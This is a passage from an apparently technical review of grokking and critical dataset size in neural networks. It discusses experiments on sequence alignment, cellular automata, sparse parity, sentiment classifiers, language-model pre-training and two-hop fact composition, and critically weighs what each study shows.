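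The network takes the two strings as input and outputs the whole table. Its answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. A network that got each of the 25 calculated cells right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 78 per cent of tables correctly.

### The fastest training set is not the largest

So and colleagues trained transformers on ten sizes of training set: 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs of strings. They used five seeds at each size and 160 examples per step, and checked accuracy every 100 steps until step 50,000.

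They define the critical size as the smallest at which at least one run reaches a chosen held-out accuracy, usually 98 per cent. The optimal size is the one at which runs reach that accuracy in the fewest steps on average. For alignment, the optimal size was in the middle of the range tested, whereas it would have been the largest size if more data always helped. The experiment locates the optimum only roughly because the gap between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs is wide.

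The pattern held for networks with three to six layers and with eight, for strings of four letters, and when the researchers scored single cells instead of whole tables. It also held when they halved or doubled the number of examples per training step and when they weakened weight decay, although the optimal training set size changed. Without any weight decay, fewer runs reached high accuracy, so the evidence for the pattern is weaker in that case.

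For three-digit multiplication, by contrast, more data sped up learning over much of the range tested, from 500 to 500,000 of the million possible problems. Neither this task nor ten-digit addition had an intermediate training set size at which learning was fastest.

The slowdown also appeared in tables of edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Larger training sets again took more steps when networks multiplied four-digit numbers and wrote out the partial products before the sum.

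### Steps, passes and missing runs

The result depends on counting steps. Because every step uses 160 examples, a run of 50,000 steps shows the network eight million examples, whatever the size of the training set:

| Training pairs | Share of all possible pairs | Passes through the set in 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 40,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 800 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 80 |

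When So and colleagues counted epochs instead of steps, larger training sets needed fewer of them, and the optimum in the middle disappeared. A reader counting epochs would therefore conclude from the same runs that more examples speed up learning. Steps are the better measure of computation here, since each step takes about the same amount.

Leaving unsuccessful runs out of the averages could make learning look faster than it is at training set sizes just above the critical one. At the largest sizes, it removes the slowest runs, so the averages understate the slowdown.

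A run also needs to pass the threshold only once, and its accuracy may drop again afterwards. The recorded thresholds are spaced for checks on 80 tables, so a run must get at least 79 right to reach 98 per cent. A network with a true accuracy of 95 per cent would do that on about 9 per cent of random sets of 80, so some recorded times are probably a little early.

The larger training sets slowed learning but still led to high accuracy on new pairs, and So and colleagues don't claim that larger sets are worse in the long run.

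### Telling the rule from memorised examples

So and colleagues found that, near the training-set size at which networks began to generalise, adding examples could reduce the number of steps needed to fit the training set. If the network were memorising tables one by one, fitting more tables should take longer. A partly learned rule would explain the speed-up, because it fills in many cells of every table at once.

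To test this, they added four random bits to the end of each table. The bits follow no rule, so the network can get them right only by memorising them or by luck. The researchers then tracked training accuracy on both the tables and the random bits, and held-out accuracy on the tables.

With small training sets, the network learned the tables and the random bits at the same pace and held-out accuracy stayed near zero, so it was apparently memorising both. With larger sets, it learned the tables before the bits, even though a table has 36 numbers and the random suffix only four bits. The tables' lead over the bits grew at about the same time as held-out accuracy, and the two were nearly equal early in learning.

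This is good evidence that the rule helps the network fit its training set. It measures memorisation less exactly, because memorising four arbitrary bits may be harder or easier than memorising the parts of a table that the network can't yet calculate. It also doesn't explain why the rule itself takes longer to learn from a large training set.

*A Data-Scaling Sweet Spot in Structured Algorithmic Learning*, a related version of the work, emphasizes exact fitting: more data helps a network find the rule but also changes how much it still has to fit exactly. On that account, large outputs should cause the slowdown. However, an intermediate training-set size was also best when the network predicted only nine cells of the alignment table. That test used one run per size, so it is only weak evidence that output size is not the main cause.

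### Chance patterns in small samples

The newer explanation, from So and colleagues, is that accidental patterns in a small sample help a network start learning. They studied this with elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every update, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The network saw a row of 20 cells and had to predict the next eight rows.

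Three of the possible rules differ in how much a network can predict from part of the input:

- Under Rule 110, the new cell is 1 unless the three old cells are 111, 100 or 000.
- Under Rule 90, it is 1 if the two neighbours differ.
- Under Rule 150, it is 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1.

For random rows, the best possible accuracy on a single new cell is as follows:

| Rule | Without looking at any cell | From the best single cell | From the best two cells | From all three |
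|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The networks learned the rules in different ways, even though the output has the same length under every rule. So and colleagues conclude that simple signals, such as an output that is usually 1 or a single cell that predicts the output, are a key factor in how easily a network learns a rule.

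Rule 90 has no such signals in the full set of rows, but a small sample has some by chance. Whenever the right-hand neighbour is 1, the new cell is the opposite of the left-hand neighbour. If the right-hand neighbour is 1 in 52 per cent of the sample, guessing the opposite of the left-hand neighbour is correct 52 per cent of the time. That pulls training slightly towards a cell that matters. The share of 1s in a given position typically differs from a half by about 1.6 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 random rows, but by only 0.16 points in a sample of 100,000.

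The researchers then created the signal deliberately by training networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20, which makes the same guess correct about 70 per cent of the time at the first update. The networks generalised sooner, even though the test rows were still uniformly random. This is stronger evidence than the observation that chance patterns fade in larger samples, because the researchers changed the patterns directly. But rows with many ones also differ from random rows in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate one signal as the cause.

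The explanation may not apply to alignment, because alignment tables have strong simple signals at every dataset size. In the first calculated cell, for example, the answer is −4 for three quarters of all pairs, because two random letters from an alphabet of four usually differ. It is unclear how much a network would gain from additional chance patterns.

### Repeated examples against fresh ones

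The same question arises when an experimenter can generate unlimited examples and must choose between showing the network a new one every time and repeating a smaller set. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) compared these options while keeping the total number of examples shown, including repeats, the same. At a fixed batch size, this also fixes the number of training steps.

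One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and a million. The score was the number of divisors, from 1 to 100, that the network predicted correctly. Another task was to multiply two integers from the same range modulo 67.

| Distinct examples | Divisors correct, after about 1 billion examples shown | Multiplication runs reaching 99% accuracy, after 600 million shown |
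|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | about 38 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 0 of 30 |
| new examples throughout | 27 | 0 of 30 |

Very small training sets led to overfitting, and very large ones slowed learning. For the divisor task, the best set size grew with the total number of examples shown during training. Sets of 1 and 5 million examples performed best after 30 million had been shown. The best size was 10 million when 150 to 300 million had been shown, and 25 million from 450 million onwards.

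Some of the failures in the table were probably slow runs. When Charton and Kempe raised the budget for multiplication to 2 billion, 5 of 19 networks trained on 100 million examples learned the task, but none of the networks trained on new examples did.

Repetition also helps when most of the examples are new. In a second set of experiments, a quarter of the examples shown came from a fixed random set of 50,000, and the rest were new. Models averaged 67 correct divisors, compared with 25 when trained on new examples alone. Choosing the repeated examples carefully worked little or no better than picking them at random. But repeated and new examples had to appear in the same batches. When each batch contained only one kind, the number of correct divisors never rose above 15 in experiments with a pool of 100 million examples. Chance patterns in the repeated set don't obviously explain this,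 since separating the batches leaves those patterns in place.

Charton and Kempe saw no long delay between fitting and generalising, and they used millions of examples where grokking experiments use hundreds or thousands. Their results are therefore evidence about whether and how soon a network learns within a given budget, not about grokking itself.

### Parity, where the small set wins by either count

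The comparison is clearer with sparse parity. Each input is a string of 20 bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of six particular bits are 1. The model isn't told which six. There are 2^20 possible inputs, about a million.

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 10,000 of these inputs for 1,000 epochs. Almost all the network shapes they tried reached perfect held-out accuracy. A four-layer network also succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with 1,000,000. Its training error also stayed high, so it had learned neither the examples nor the rule by the time training stopped.

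In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained simple two-layer networks on the same task, using the whole training set at every step so that one step was one epoch for every dataset size. Training converged in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but took more than 2,000 with all the million or so possible inputs. The smaller set also needed only about a hundredth of the computation. Random variation between batches can't explain the difference, because there were no separate batches.

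Their explanation is that chance imbalances in a small sample make the second layer's weights grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first layer. The first layer has to find the relevant bits, but the size of its updates depends on the second layer's weights, which start out small. They analyse a simplified case mathematically, with one hidden unit and two relevant bits out of d. With N examples, the second layer initially grows at a rate of about 1/√N, compared with about 1/d on the full set of inputs. For d = 100 and N = 400, these rates are 1/20 and 1/100, leaving out constants.

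If this is right, the imbalances don't need to contain any information about the task. Liu, Goel and colleagues tested this by first training networks on a small set with random answers and then switching to the large set with the correct ones. This sped up learning about as much as starting with a small set with correct answers.

They also built small training sets in which both answers were equally common and no single bit predicted the answer. Training was still faster than on the full set. This result seems to conflict with So and colleagues' explanation for Rule 90, which is itself a parity of two bits, because the balancing removed the signals emphasised in that explanation. But chance patterns involving pairs of bits remained, so the two accounts may still be compatible.

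The advantage of small sets also depends on how the networks are trained. When the weights in each layer started at suitable sizes, the two-layer networks learned parity as fast from the full set as from the small one. Giving each layer its own learning rate greatly reduced the gap. Liu, Goel and colleagues don't expect repetition to speed up every task. Linear regression shows no such gap, and they doubt that one would be visible in much ordinary text, which already contains many near-duplicates and has less clear structure.

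## Film reviews and language-model pre-training

Zhu and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to extend the idea of a critical dataset size to language. They trained small transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Unlike modular addition or sequence alignment, this task has no exact rule that a network could learn and apply to every new case. Such classifiers don't normally grok, so the researchers first had to create a delay between fitting the training reviews and generalising to new ones, and much of what they measured depends on how they did so.

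### A delay made by large starting weights

They adapted a method from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, which multiplies all of a network's starting weights by a constant. The idea behind it is that a network with a large parameter norm can fit its training set in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. The solutions that generalise lie mostly near some smaller norm, w_c. A network that starts far above w_c finds a nearby solution that only fits the training set. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the norm reaches w_c. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ per step from a starting value w₀, the wait is

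t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Standard starting weights are usually small enough that there is nothing to wait for.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same design. When the starting weights were twice the standard size, the time to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When they were half the standard size, the network always generalised quickly. The researchers also removed nearly all of the delay in generalising on modular addition by holding a transformer's weight norm at a small constant value.

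The effect was weaker on film reviews. An LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, was trained on 1,000 IMDB reviews. With starting weights at six times the standard size, it fitted the reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. With standard starting weights, it generalised early. The first run had a weight decay of 1 and the second had none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. With the full dataset of 50,000 reviews, training error and test error depended on the norm of the weights in much the same way, so this kind of delay can't arise.

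### What set the timing on IMDB

Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with starting weights ten times the standard size, a weight decay of 0.01 and no dropout. On IMDB, the model fitted nearly all the training reviews while test accuracy stayed at chance level, 50 per cent. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87 per cent.

Their settings roughly predict this delay. AdamW, the training algorithm they used, shrinks every weight at each step by the learning rate times the weight decay, here 0.001 × 0.01, or one part in 100,000. If the learning rate stays constant and nothing else moves the weights, undoing a tenfold enlargement takes ln(10) × 100,000, or about 230,000 steps. That is the right order of magnitude, and the calculation uses no property of film reviews. In their modular addition runs, weight decay was a hundred times stronger and the slowest generalisation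 took about 3,500 steps, a hundredth as long. The task and network also differed, so the exact match is probably a coincidence, but it fits the idea that weight decay largely determines the delay.

### Looking for the three regimes in text

Zhu and colleagues looked for their three regimes (memorisation only, grokking, and fitting and generalising at the same time) by training on random fractions of each dataset. IMDB had about 21,000 training reviews, and Yelp, a business review site, had about 352,000.

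| Task | Too little data | Near the critical size | Plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | under 50% test accuracy with 1,500 examples | 100%, after about 3,500 steps | 100%, after about 500 steps |
| IMDB | about 67% | rises gradually to about 80% | still takes about 400,000 steps |
| Yelp | no clear case | delayed generalisation with a tenth of the data | fitting and generalising coincide |

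Only modular addition shows all three regimes clearly. On IMDB, the networks with too little data still did much better than chance, so they had learned something general. The third regime seems to be missing, because generalisation still took about 400,000 steps on the larger training sets. This is expected if weight decay sets the timing.

On Yelp, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. That tenth is still about 35,000 reviews, more than the IMDB training set. The delay in generalisation disappeared with more data. *Omnigrok* predicts this because a larger training set widens the range of norms at which a network generalises. The Yelp results are therefore reasonable evidence that plentiful data can remove an artificial delay, but they show no point at which generalisation collapses.

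Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the change is smoother in language than in arithmetic, and suggest that this is because of larger datasets and messier representations. But their definition of the critical size requires only that expected test accuracy at convergence reach a set level, ε, so even a smooth learning curve has a critical size if it rises to ε. On a gradual curve like Yelp's, lowering ε by a few points could make the critical size several times smaller. In modular addition the choice of ε hardly matters, because accuracy goes from poor to perfect over a narrow range of sizes.

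These experiments show that an artificially induced delay in generalization on text can depend on the amount of data. They don't show a sharp threshold in ordinary training. Showing one would require repeating the sweep over dataset sizes with standard starting weights and finding an abrupt change.

In a third text task, generalisation was again slow on small training sets and fast on larger ones. Zhu and colleagues describe the task as instruction tuning, which normally means teaching a pre-trained language model to follow written instructions for many tasks. They instead trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on a single classification task based on biomedical questions. The task had 6,500 training examples, and training accuracy fluctuated considerably. The result is further evidence about small text classifiers, but little evidence about instruction tuning as developers practise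 it.

### Do larger models need more text?

Zhu and colleagues also varied the network's width from 16 to 256 and its depth from two layers to six on IMDB. Wider and deeper networks needed a larger share of the reviews to reach a given accuracy. Averaged over all training-set sizes, accuracy fell as width increased.

This is the opposite of the usual finding for language models, that a larger model needs less data to reach the same error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their restricted set-up makes the task unusually hard. The enlarged weights could also be responsible. The effect of multiplying the weights in every layer by ten can compound in a deeper network, so the larger networks may have started further from a solution that generalises. Repeating the experiment with standard weights would separate this effect from a real need for more data.

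Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, provide better evidence on this question. They first trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained models on different amounts of web text, divided into passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model's error on new text rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity. The turning point was at roughly 100,000 passages and depended on the number of parameters.

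Their explanation is that a model with no room to store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. On this account, larger models do need more text before they start to generalise, because they have more room to memorise. Morris and colleagues call this shift to generalising grokking, but they are describing a change as the dataset grows, not a delay during training. The models also trained for a million steps on 2,048 passages at a time, or about 20,000 passes through a set of 100,000 passages, which is very different from how developers train large language models.

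### Reading each text once

During pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It typically sees most of the text only once, which undermines the comparison between fitted and unseen examples that the definition of grokking relies on.

In a single pass, the training program measures the error on each passage before using that passage to adjust the parameters, so the training error is measured on unseen text. It can't fall to zero long before the held-out error does, because the two measure nearly the same thing. Duplicates complicate this, since a passage the model hasn't reached may be a near copy of one it has already trained on.

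Large models also have too little capacity to store all their training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of the text's size on disk. Even compressed, the text would be far too large to fit.

They also measured how hard it becomes to tell training passages from unseen ones as the training set grows. Their test labels a passage as training text if the model's error on it is low. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test scored 0.96 with 19 million training passages and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is the score for random guessing. Both training sets were small by the standards of current models.

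A study of grokking in pre-training therefore needs substitutes for the training set and the held-out set, and its findings depend on which ones it uses.

### Grammar with familiar and unfamiliar phrases

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) based their substitutes on grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and the other not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A pair counts as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

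They extracted the shortest span from each pair that contains the error and the context needed to detect it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, they classified the pair as exposed and used it as a proxy for a training example. Otherwise, they classified it as unexposed and used it as a proxy for a held-out example.

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between the exposed group reaching 80 per cent accuracy and the unexposed group doing so. In three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, the lags were:

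| Grammatical contrast | Pairs exposed / unexposed | Lag in each run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| students perform / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

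Five of the six suitable contrasts showed a lag. The sixth, also between determiners and nouns, had no lag in any run, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. Most of BLiMP's 67 contrasts were unsuitable because the models learned them too early or never learned them well, or because too few pairs were exposed.

To check whether the lags could have arisen by chance in groups of these sizes, the researchers randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. Random groups rarely produced lags as long as the real ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out word frequency. A phrase that appears in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen that exact phrase. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words would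 be a stronger test.

The definition of exposure is also loose. A pair counts as exposed even if the phrase first appears in training near the end of the 2,000 steps, after the model has learned to answer correctly. Muckatira and colleagues point out that an unexposed phrase can follow a rule that appears in thousands of other training sentences.

These models never came close to fitting their training set. Their error on the web text kept falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Their preference for grammatical sentences also grew fairly gradually when the researchers measured it by the difference in log-probability. These results show that models learn to handle familiar phrases somewhat before unfamiliar ones. That is a form of delayed generalisation, but it lacks the long period of perfect training accuracy that makes grokking surprising.

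The exposed group was generally ahead in the smaller and larger models too. On most contrasts, the unexposed group reached 80 per cent sooner in the 35-million-parameter model than in the 130-million-parameter one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has to find general patterns earlier because it has less room to memorise, which would agree with the capacity argument. But the largest model also trained with half the learning rate, which alone could have slowed it.

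### Delays in a seven-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in a much larger model, OLMoE. It has 7 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Its developers published copies saved during pre-training. Li, Fan and Zhou examined ten of them, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million, on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and chemistry.

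They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's error on it was below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They counted a test question as learned once the model answered it correctly at nearly every later checkpoint. They then sorted passages and questions into groups by the step at which this happened, and matched each group of passages to the group of questions with the most similar wording. The published version, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, gives these delays for mathematics:

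| Passages memorised by step | Matched questions learned by step | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different parts of the data are grokked at different times. They conclude that harder material takes longer both to memorise and to generalise from.

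"Memorised" overstates what they measured. They set the threshold separately for each subject so that 20 to 25 per cent of the passages would qualify as memorised before the end of training. In a check on the chemistry texts, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At those levels, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of between 14 and 22 per cent, which a model can also do on ordinary predictable prose it has never seen.

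The model had probably not seen most of the first group. By step 5,000, it had gone through less than half a per cent of the training it would have by step 1.1 million. If the sampled passages were spread evenly through the training text, the model had yet to see over 99 per cent of those "memorised" at that point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the error on a passage can settle before the model reaches it. They attribute this to the model interpolating between texts it has already learned, which earlier work might have called generalisation.

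The matching may also create some of the delay. The researchers focused on passages that the model fitted early, and most of the remaining checkpoints come later, so even random matching would often give a positive gap. A comparison with random matches would show how much of the delay depends on the content. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest measurable delay is one interval.

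The two sides of the comparison also test different abilities, predicting web text and answering questions. Before each test, Li and colleagues briefly trained the checkpoint to follow instructions. For mathematics, this meant three passes through a set of worked problems. Muckatira and colleagues object that this training makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pre-training alone.

The internal measurements are more informative. After the error on a group of passages had settled, the model sent related passages through increasingly similar sequences of subnetworks. This didn't happen consistently between mathematics and code, so the change wasn't simply in how the model handled all text. The similarity correlated with test performance at an absolute value of at least 0.92. But there were at most ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will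 correlate strongly. There is good evidence that the model kept reorganising internally after its error had levelled off, but weaker evidence that this improved the test results.

### Varying the amount of text

Neither study varied the amount or diversity of the training data. Muckatira and colleagues compared test items within the same runs, and Li and colleagues studied a single pre-training run. The studies therefore can't show whether a larger or more varied corpus would have shortened the delays, or whether pre-training has a critical dataset size.

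Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, came closer. They trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and tested whether it could copy. They gave it 50 sequences of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether the model could complete it. The training error levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying was still poor at 10 billion and improved abruptly at around 15 billion.

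Lv and colleagues then halved and doubled the batch size, which changes how much text the model has read by a given step. Copying appeared after about 38,000 steps in all three cases, although the model with the largest batches had by then read four times as much text as the one with the smallest. They compare this with Wang and colleagues' finding that the number of facts doesn't affect the speed of grokking, which challenges the idea of a critical data size.

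The comparison is loose, because changing the batch size doesn't change the pool of text the model learns from. Every model read mostly new text at every step. The experiment shows that the number of updates mattered more than the number of tokens for learning to copy, and a higher learning rate also made copying appear earlier. Testing whether the size of the corpus matters would have required keeping the batch size and number of steps the same and repeating a smaller collection of text.

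## Two-hop facts: the ratio of inferred to atomic facts

Wang and colleagues trained networks to chain pairs of invented facts. Inventing the facts let them control how many there were and how often the training data combined them, which is hard to do with a pre-training corpus. They concluded that grokking depends on the distribution of the training data rather than its size, and above all on the inferred-to-atomic ratio φ. This conclusion is the most direct challenge to the idea of a critical dataset size. In their main experiments, however, φ is also a training fraction, so other studies are needed to tell whether the ratio itself matters.

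### An invented world of 40,000 facts

The standard version of the task has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, and each relation leads to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Because the links are random, a network has to memorise them. Two-hop facts follow a rule. Given an entity h and two relations r₁ and r₂, the network has to find the answer t by way of a bridge entity b that the question doesn't mention:

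(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

In "Barack's wife was born in 1964", the bridge is Michelle. The network has to answer at once, without writing "Michelle" first.

Wang and colleagues set aside a random 5 per cent of the atomic facts for the out-of-distribution test. The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts, plus a random selection of the two-hop facts that follow from the other 38,000. The in-distribution test used two-hop facts left out of that selection. Only the 38,000 atomic facts count towards φ.

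They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type transformer on 512 examples per step. With φ at 7.2, the model had fitted over 99 per cent of its training facts by about step 14,000, but its in-distribution accuracy had not passed 9.2 per cent. Accuracy then climbed to nearly 100 per cent, which took about 50 times as many steps as fitting. The model fitted the facts in about 23 epochs and took more than 1,100 to generalise.

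Generalisation came sooner at higher ratios. With φ at 18, accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training set. Fitting took slightly longer at high ratios but never more than 25,000 steps. Larger networks showed the same pattern in fewer steps.

Wang and colleagues then held φ at 9 and varied the number of entities, so that atomic and inferred facts grew in proportion. The curves for training and in-distribution accuracy kept their shape, and the gap between them stayed fairly constant. The researchers therefore suggest replacing "critical data size" with "critical data distribution".

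### Counting stored facts

Their explanation applies the idea of circuit efficiency to storage. Suppose there are A atomic facts. A network that memorises everything has to store each atomic fact and each of the φA inferred facts in training:

facts stored by memorising = A + φA = (1 + φ)A

A network that chains facts needs one copy of the atomic facts for the first hop. It also needs a second copy, later in the network, of every fact that serves as a second hop. The inferred facts take up no space of their own:

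facts stored by chaining ≤ 2A

Memorising and chaining store the same amount when φ is 1. Memorising stores 2.3 times as much as chaining when φ is 3.6, and 9.5 times as much when φ is 18. Both totals are proportional to A, so adding entities at a fixed φ doesn't change which method stores less. Wang and colleagues explain the size experiment this way. They also found that stronger weight decay sped up grokking, as expected from this explanation.

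This count compares what the two solutions require but doesn't estimate how long a network takes to switch between them. Its sharpest prediction, the crossing at a ratio of 1, is also untested, because the lowest ratio in the experiments was 3.6.

The network also had enough room to memorise every fact. Naming one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so memorising everything at a φ of 9 takes about 4 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the roughly 57 million parameters in the network's layers could hold about 200 million bits. The network must therefore have learned to chain facts rather than memorise them because of weight decay or some other tendency of training towards compact solutions.

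In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), Johnston, Sanz and Belrose tested the storage argument on networks with limited capacity. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and 4 properties such as a birth city. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions such as "What was Bob's mother's employer?". Earlier work had found that a transformer stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that capacity, the errors across network sizes best fitted the hypothesis that each fact was stored twice. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity before answering, the results fitted a single copy, because the network could then use the same lookup for both steps.

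The support is moderate, because the measurement relies on a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, and the study's own networks stored only about 1.6 on one-hop questions. Still, it gives the factor of two by a different method from that of Wang and colleagues, who inspected the inside of a network.

### The same ratio as a training fraction

Wang and colleagues don't calculate what share of the possible two-hop facts their training sets contained, but it follows from their design. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to a bridge entity with 20 facts of its own, of which 19 on average were available for the second hop. That makes 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 possible two-hop facts, so φ can't exceed about 19. Dividing φ by 19 gives the training fraction:

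| φ | Two-hop facts in training (2,000 entities) | Share of all possible two-hop facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% |
| 9 | 342,000 | 47% |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% |
| 18 | 684,000 | 95% |

Raising φ on a fixed graph is the same as filling in more of the table for a binary operation, and the results look the same too, with a long delay at low fractions and almost none at high ones. In the run without a delay, the training set contained 95 per cent of all the questions the model could be asked.

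This conversion doesn't depend on the number of entities, so if each entity has 20 facts, a φ of 9 means 47 per cent coverage in a graph of any size. The size experiment therefore held both the ratio and the fraction constant and can't show which of them matters.

It is also compatible with a critical dataset size as others define it, for a given task and network. A graph with twice as many entities is a larger task, with twice as many facts to memorise. If a network needs a certain φ to generalise, each graph has its own critical size, which doubles when the graph doubles in size. Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the number of examples means little unless we know how large the task is. But within one graph, networks did generalise sooner with more examples.

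Wang and colleagues plotted the size experiment in epochs, not steps. With φ at 9, one pass through the facts takes about 750 steps for 2,000 entities and 1,500 for 4,000. If the curves for the two graphs coincide when plotted by epoch, size doesn't change how many passes through the facts a network needs to generalise, but the larger graph takes twice as many steps. The choice of unit doesn't affect the relative delay, because the ratio of the time to generalise to the time to fit within a run is the same in epochs and steps.

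Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained their network on two graphs for the same number of steps. Both graphs had 20 facts per entity, but one had 200 entities and the other 2,000. On the larger graph, the network generalised much later and didn't reach full accuracy before training stopped. They attribute this to density, since each entity has all 20 relations in the smaller graph but only 20 of 200 in the larger one. But the larger graph also has ten times as many facts, so each fact came up about a tenth as often, which alone could explain much of the difference.

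### Evidence that separates ratio from fraction

On average, each atomic fact is the first hop in φ training examples and the second hop in another φ. The ratio therefore measures how much practice the network gets with each fact, while the fraction measures how much of the task is left unseen. When the two predict different results, the evidence mostly favours the ratio.

Wang and colleagues' second task already hints at this. It has 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age, and each attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. The network learns the values as atomic facts and must infer which of two entities is, for example, younger. Any two entities can be compared, so there are roughly 15 million possible comparisons. A φ of 7.2 covers less than 1 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent of the two-hop facts. The network grokked both tasks. If the pattern on the two-hop task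 continues below the lowest ratio tested, a fraction that is ample for comparison would be far too small for composition. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

A better test keeps the task the same and changes how many facts each entity has. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this with two random tables. The first maps symbols x₁ and x₂ to a bridge symbol, and the second maps the bridge and x₃ to the answer. The network is trained only on complete two-hop examples, not on the tables themselves. With n symbols, the tables have on the order of n² cells, which serve as the atomic facts, and there are on the order of n³ combinations.

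For each n, the researchers looked for the smallest training set from which a network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations within 100 epochs of fitting the training set. This size grew as n^2.26. With 50 symbols it was near 20,000 examples, and the change from failure to success was sharp. Applying the exponent to 200 symbols gives the second row of this table:

| Symbols | Table cells in use | Possible combinations | Examples needed | Examples per cell | Share of combinations |
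|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,500 | about 61,000 | about 20,000 | 5.7 | 33% |
| 200 | 56,000 | about 3.9 million | about 460,000 | 8.2 | 12% |

The necessary ratio rises by less than half, while the necessary fraction falls by almost two thirds, so someone planning a larger experiment would do much better to keep the ratio constant than the fraction. The exponent hardly depended on network size, ranging from 2.13 to 2.28 for networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. However, because the criterion allows only 100 epochs after fitting, the measurements show when the delay becomes short. Smaller training sets might be enough with longer training.

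Chang and colleagues also explain where such an exponent comes from. Suppose that "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother" both lead to Michelle, and that the training set gives the same birth year for both. This is one piece of evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. A learner that accepts it can take a birthplace it has seen for "Barack's wife" and give it for "Sasha's mother". If a learner requires k shared examples before it treats two phrases as equivalent, the amount of data it needs grows as

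n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

leaving out logarithms. This gives an exponent of 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, close to the measured value, and it never exceeds 2.5.

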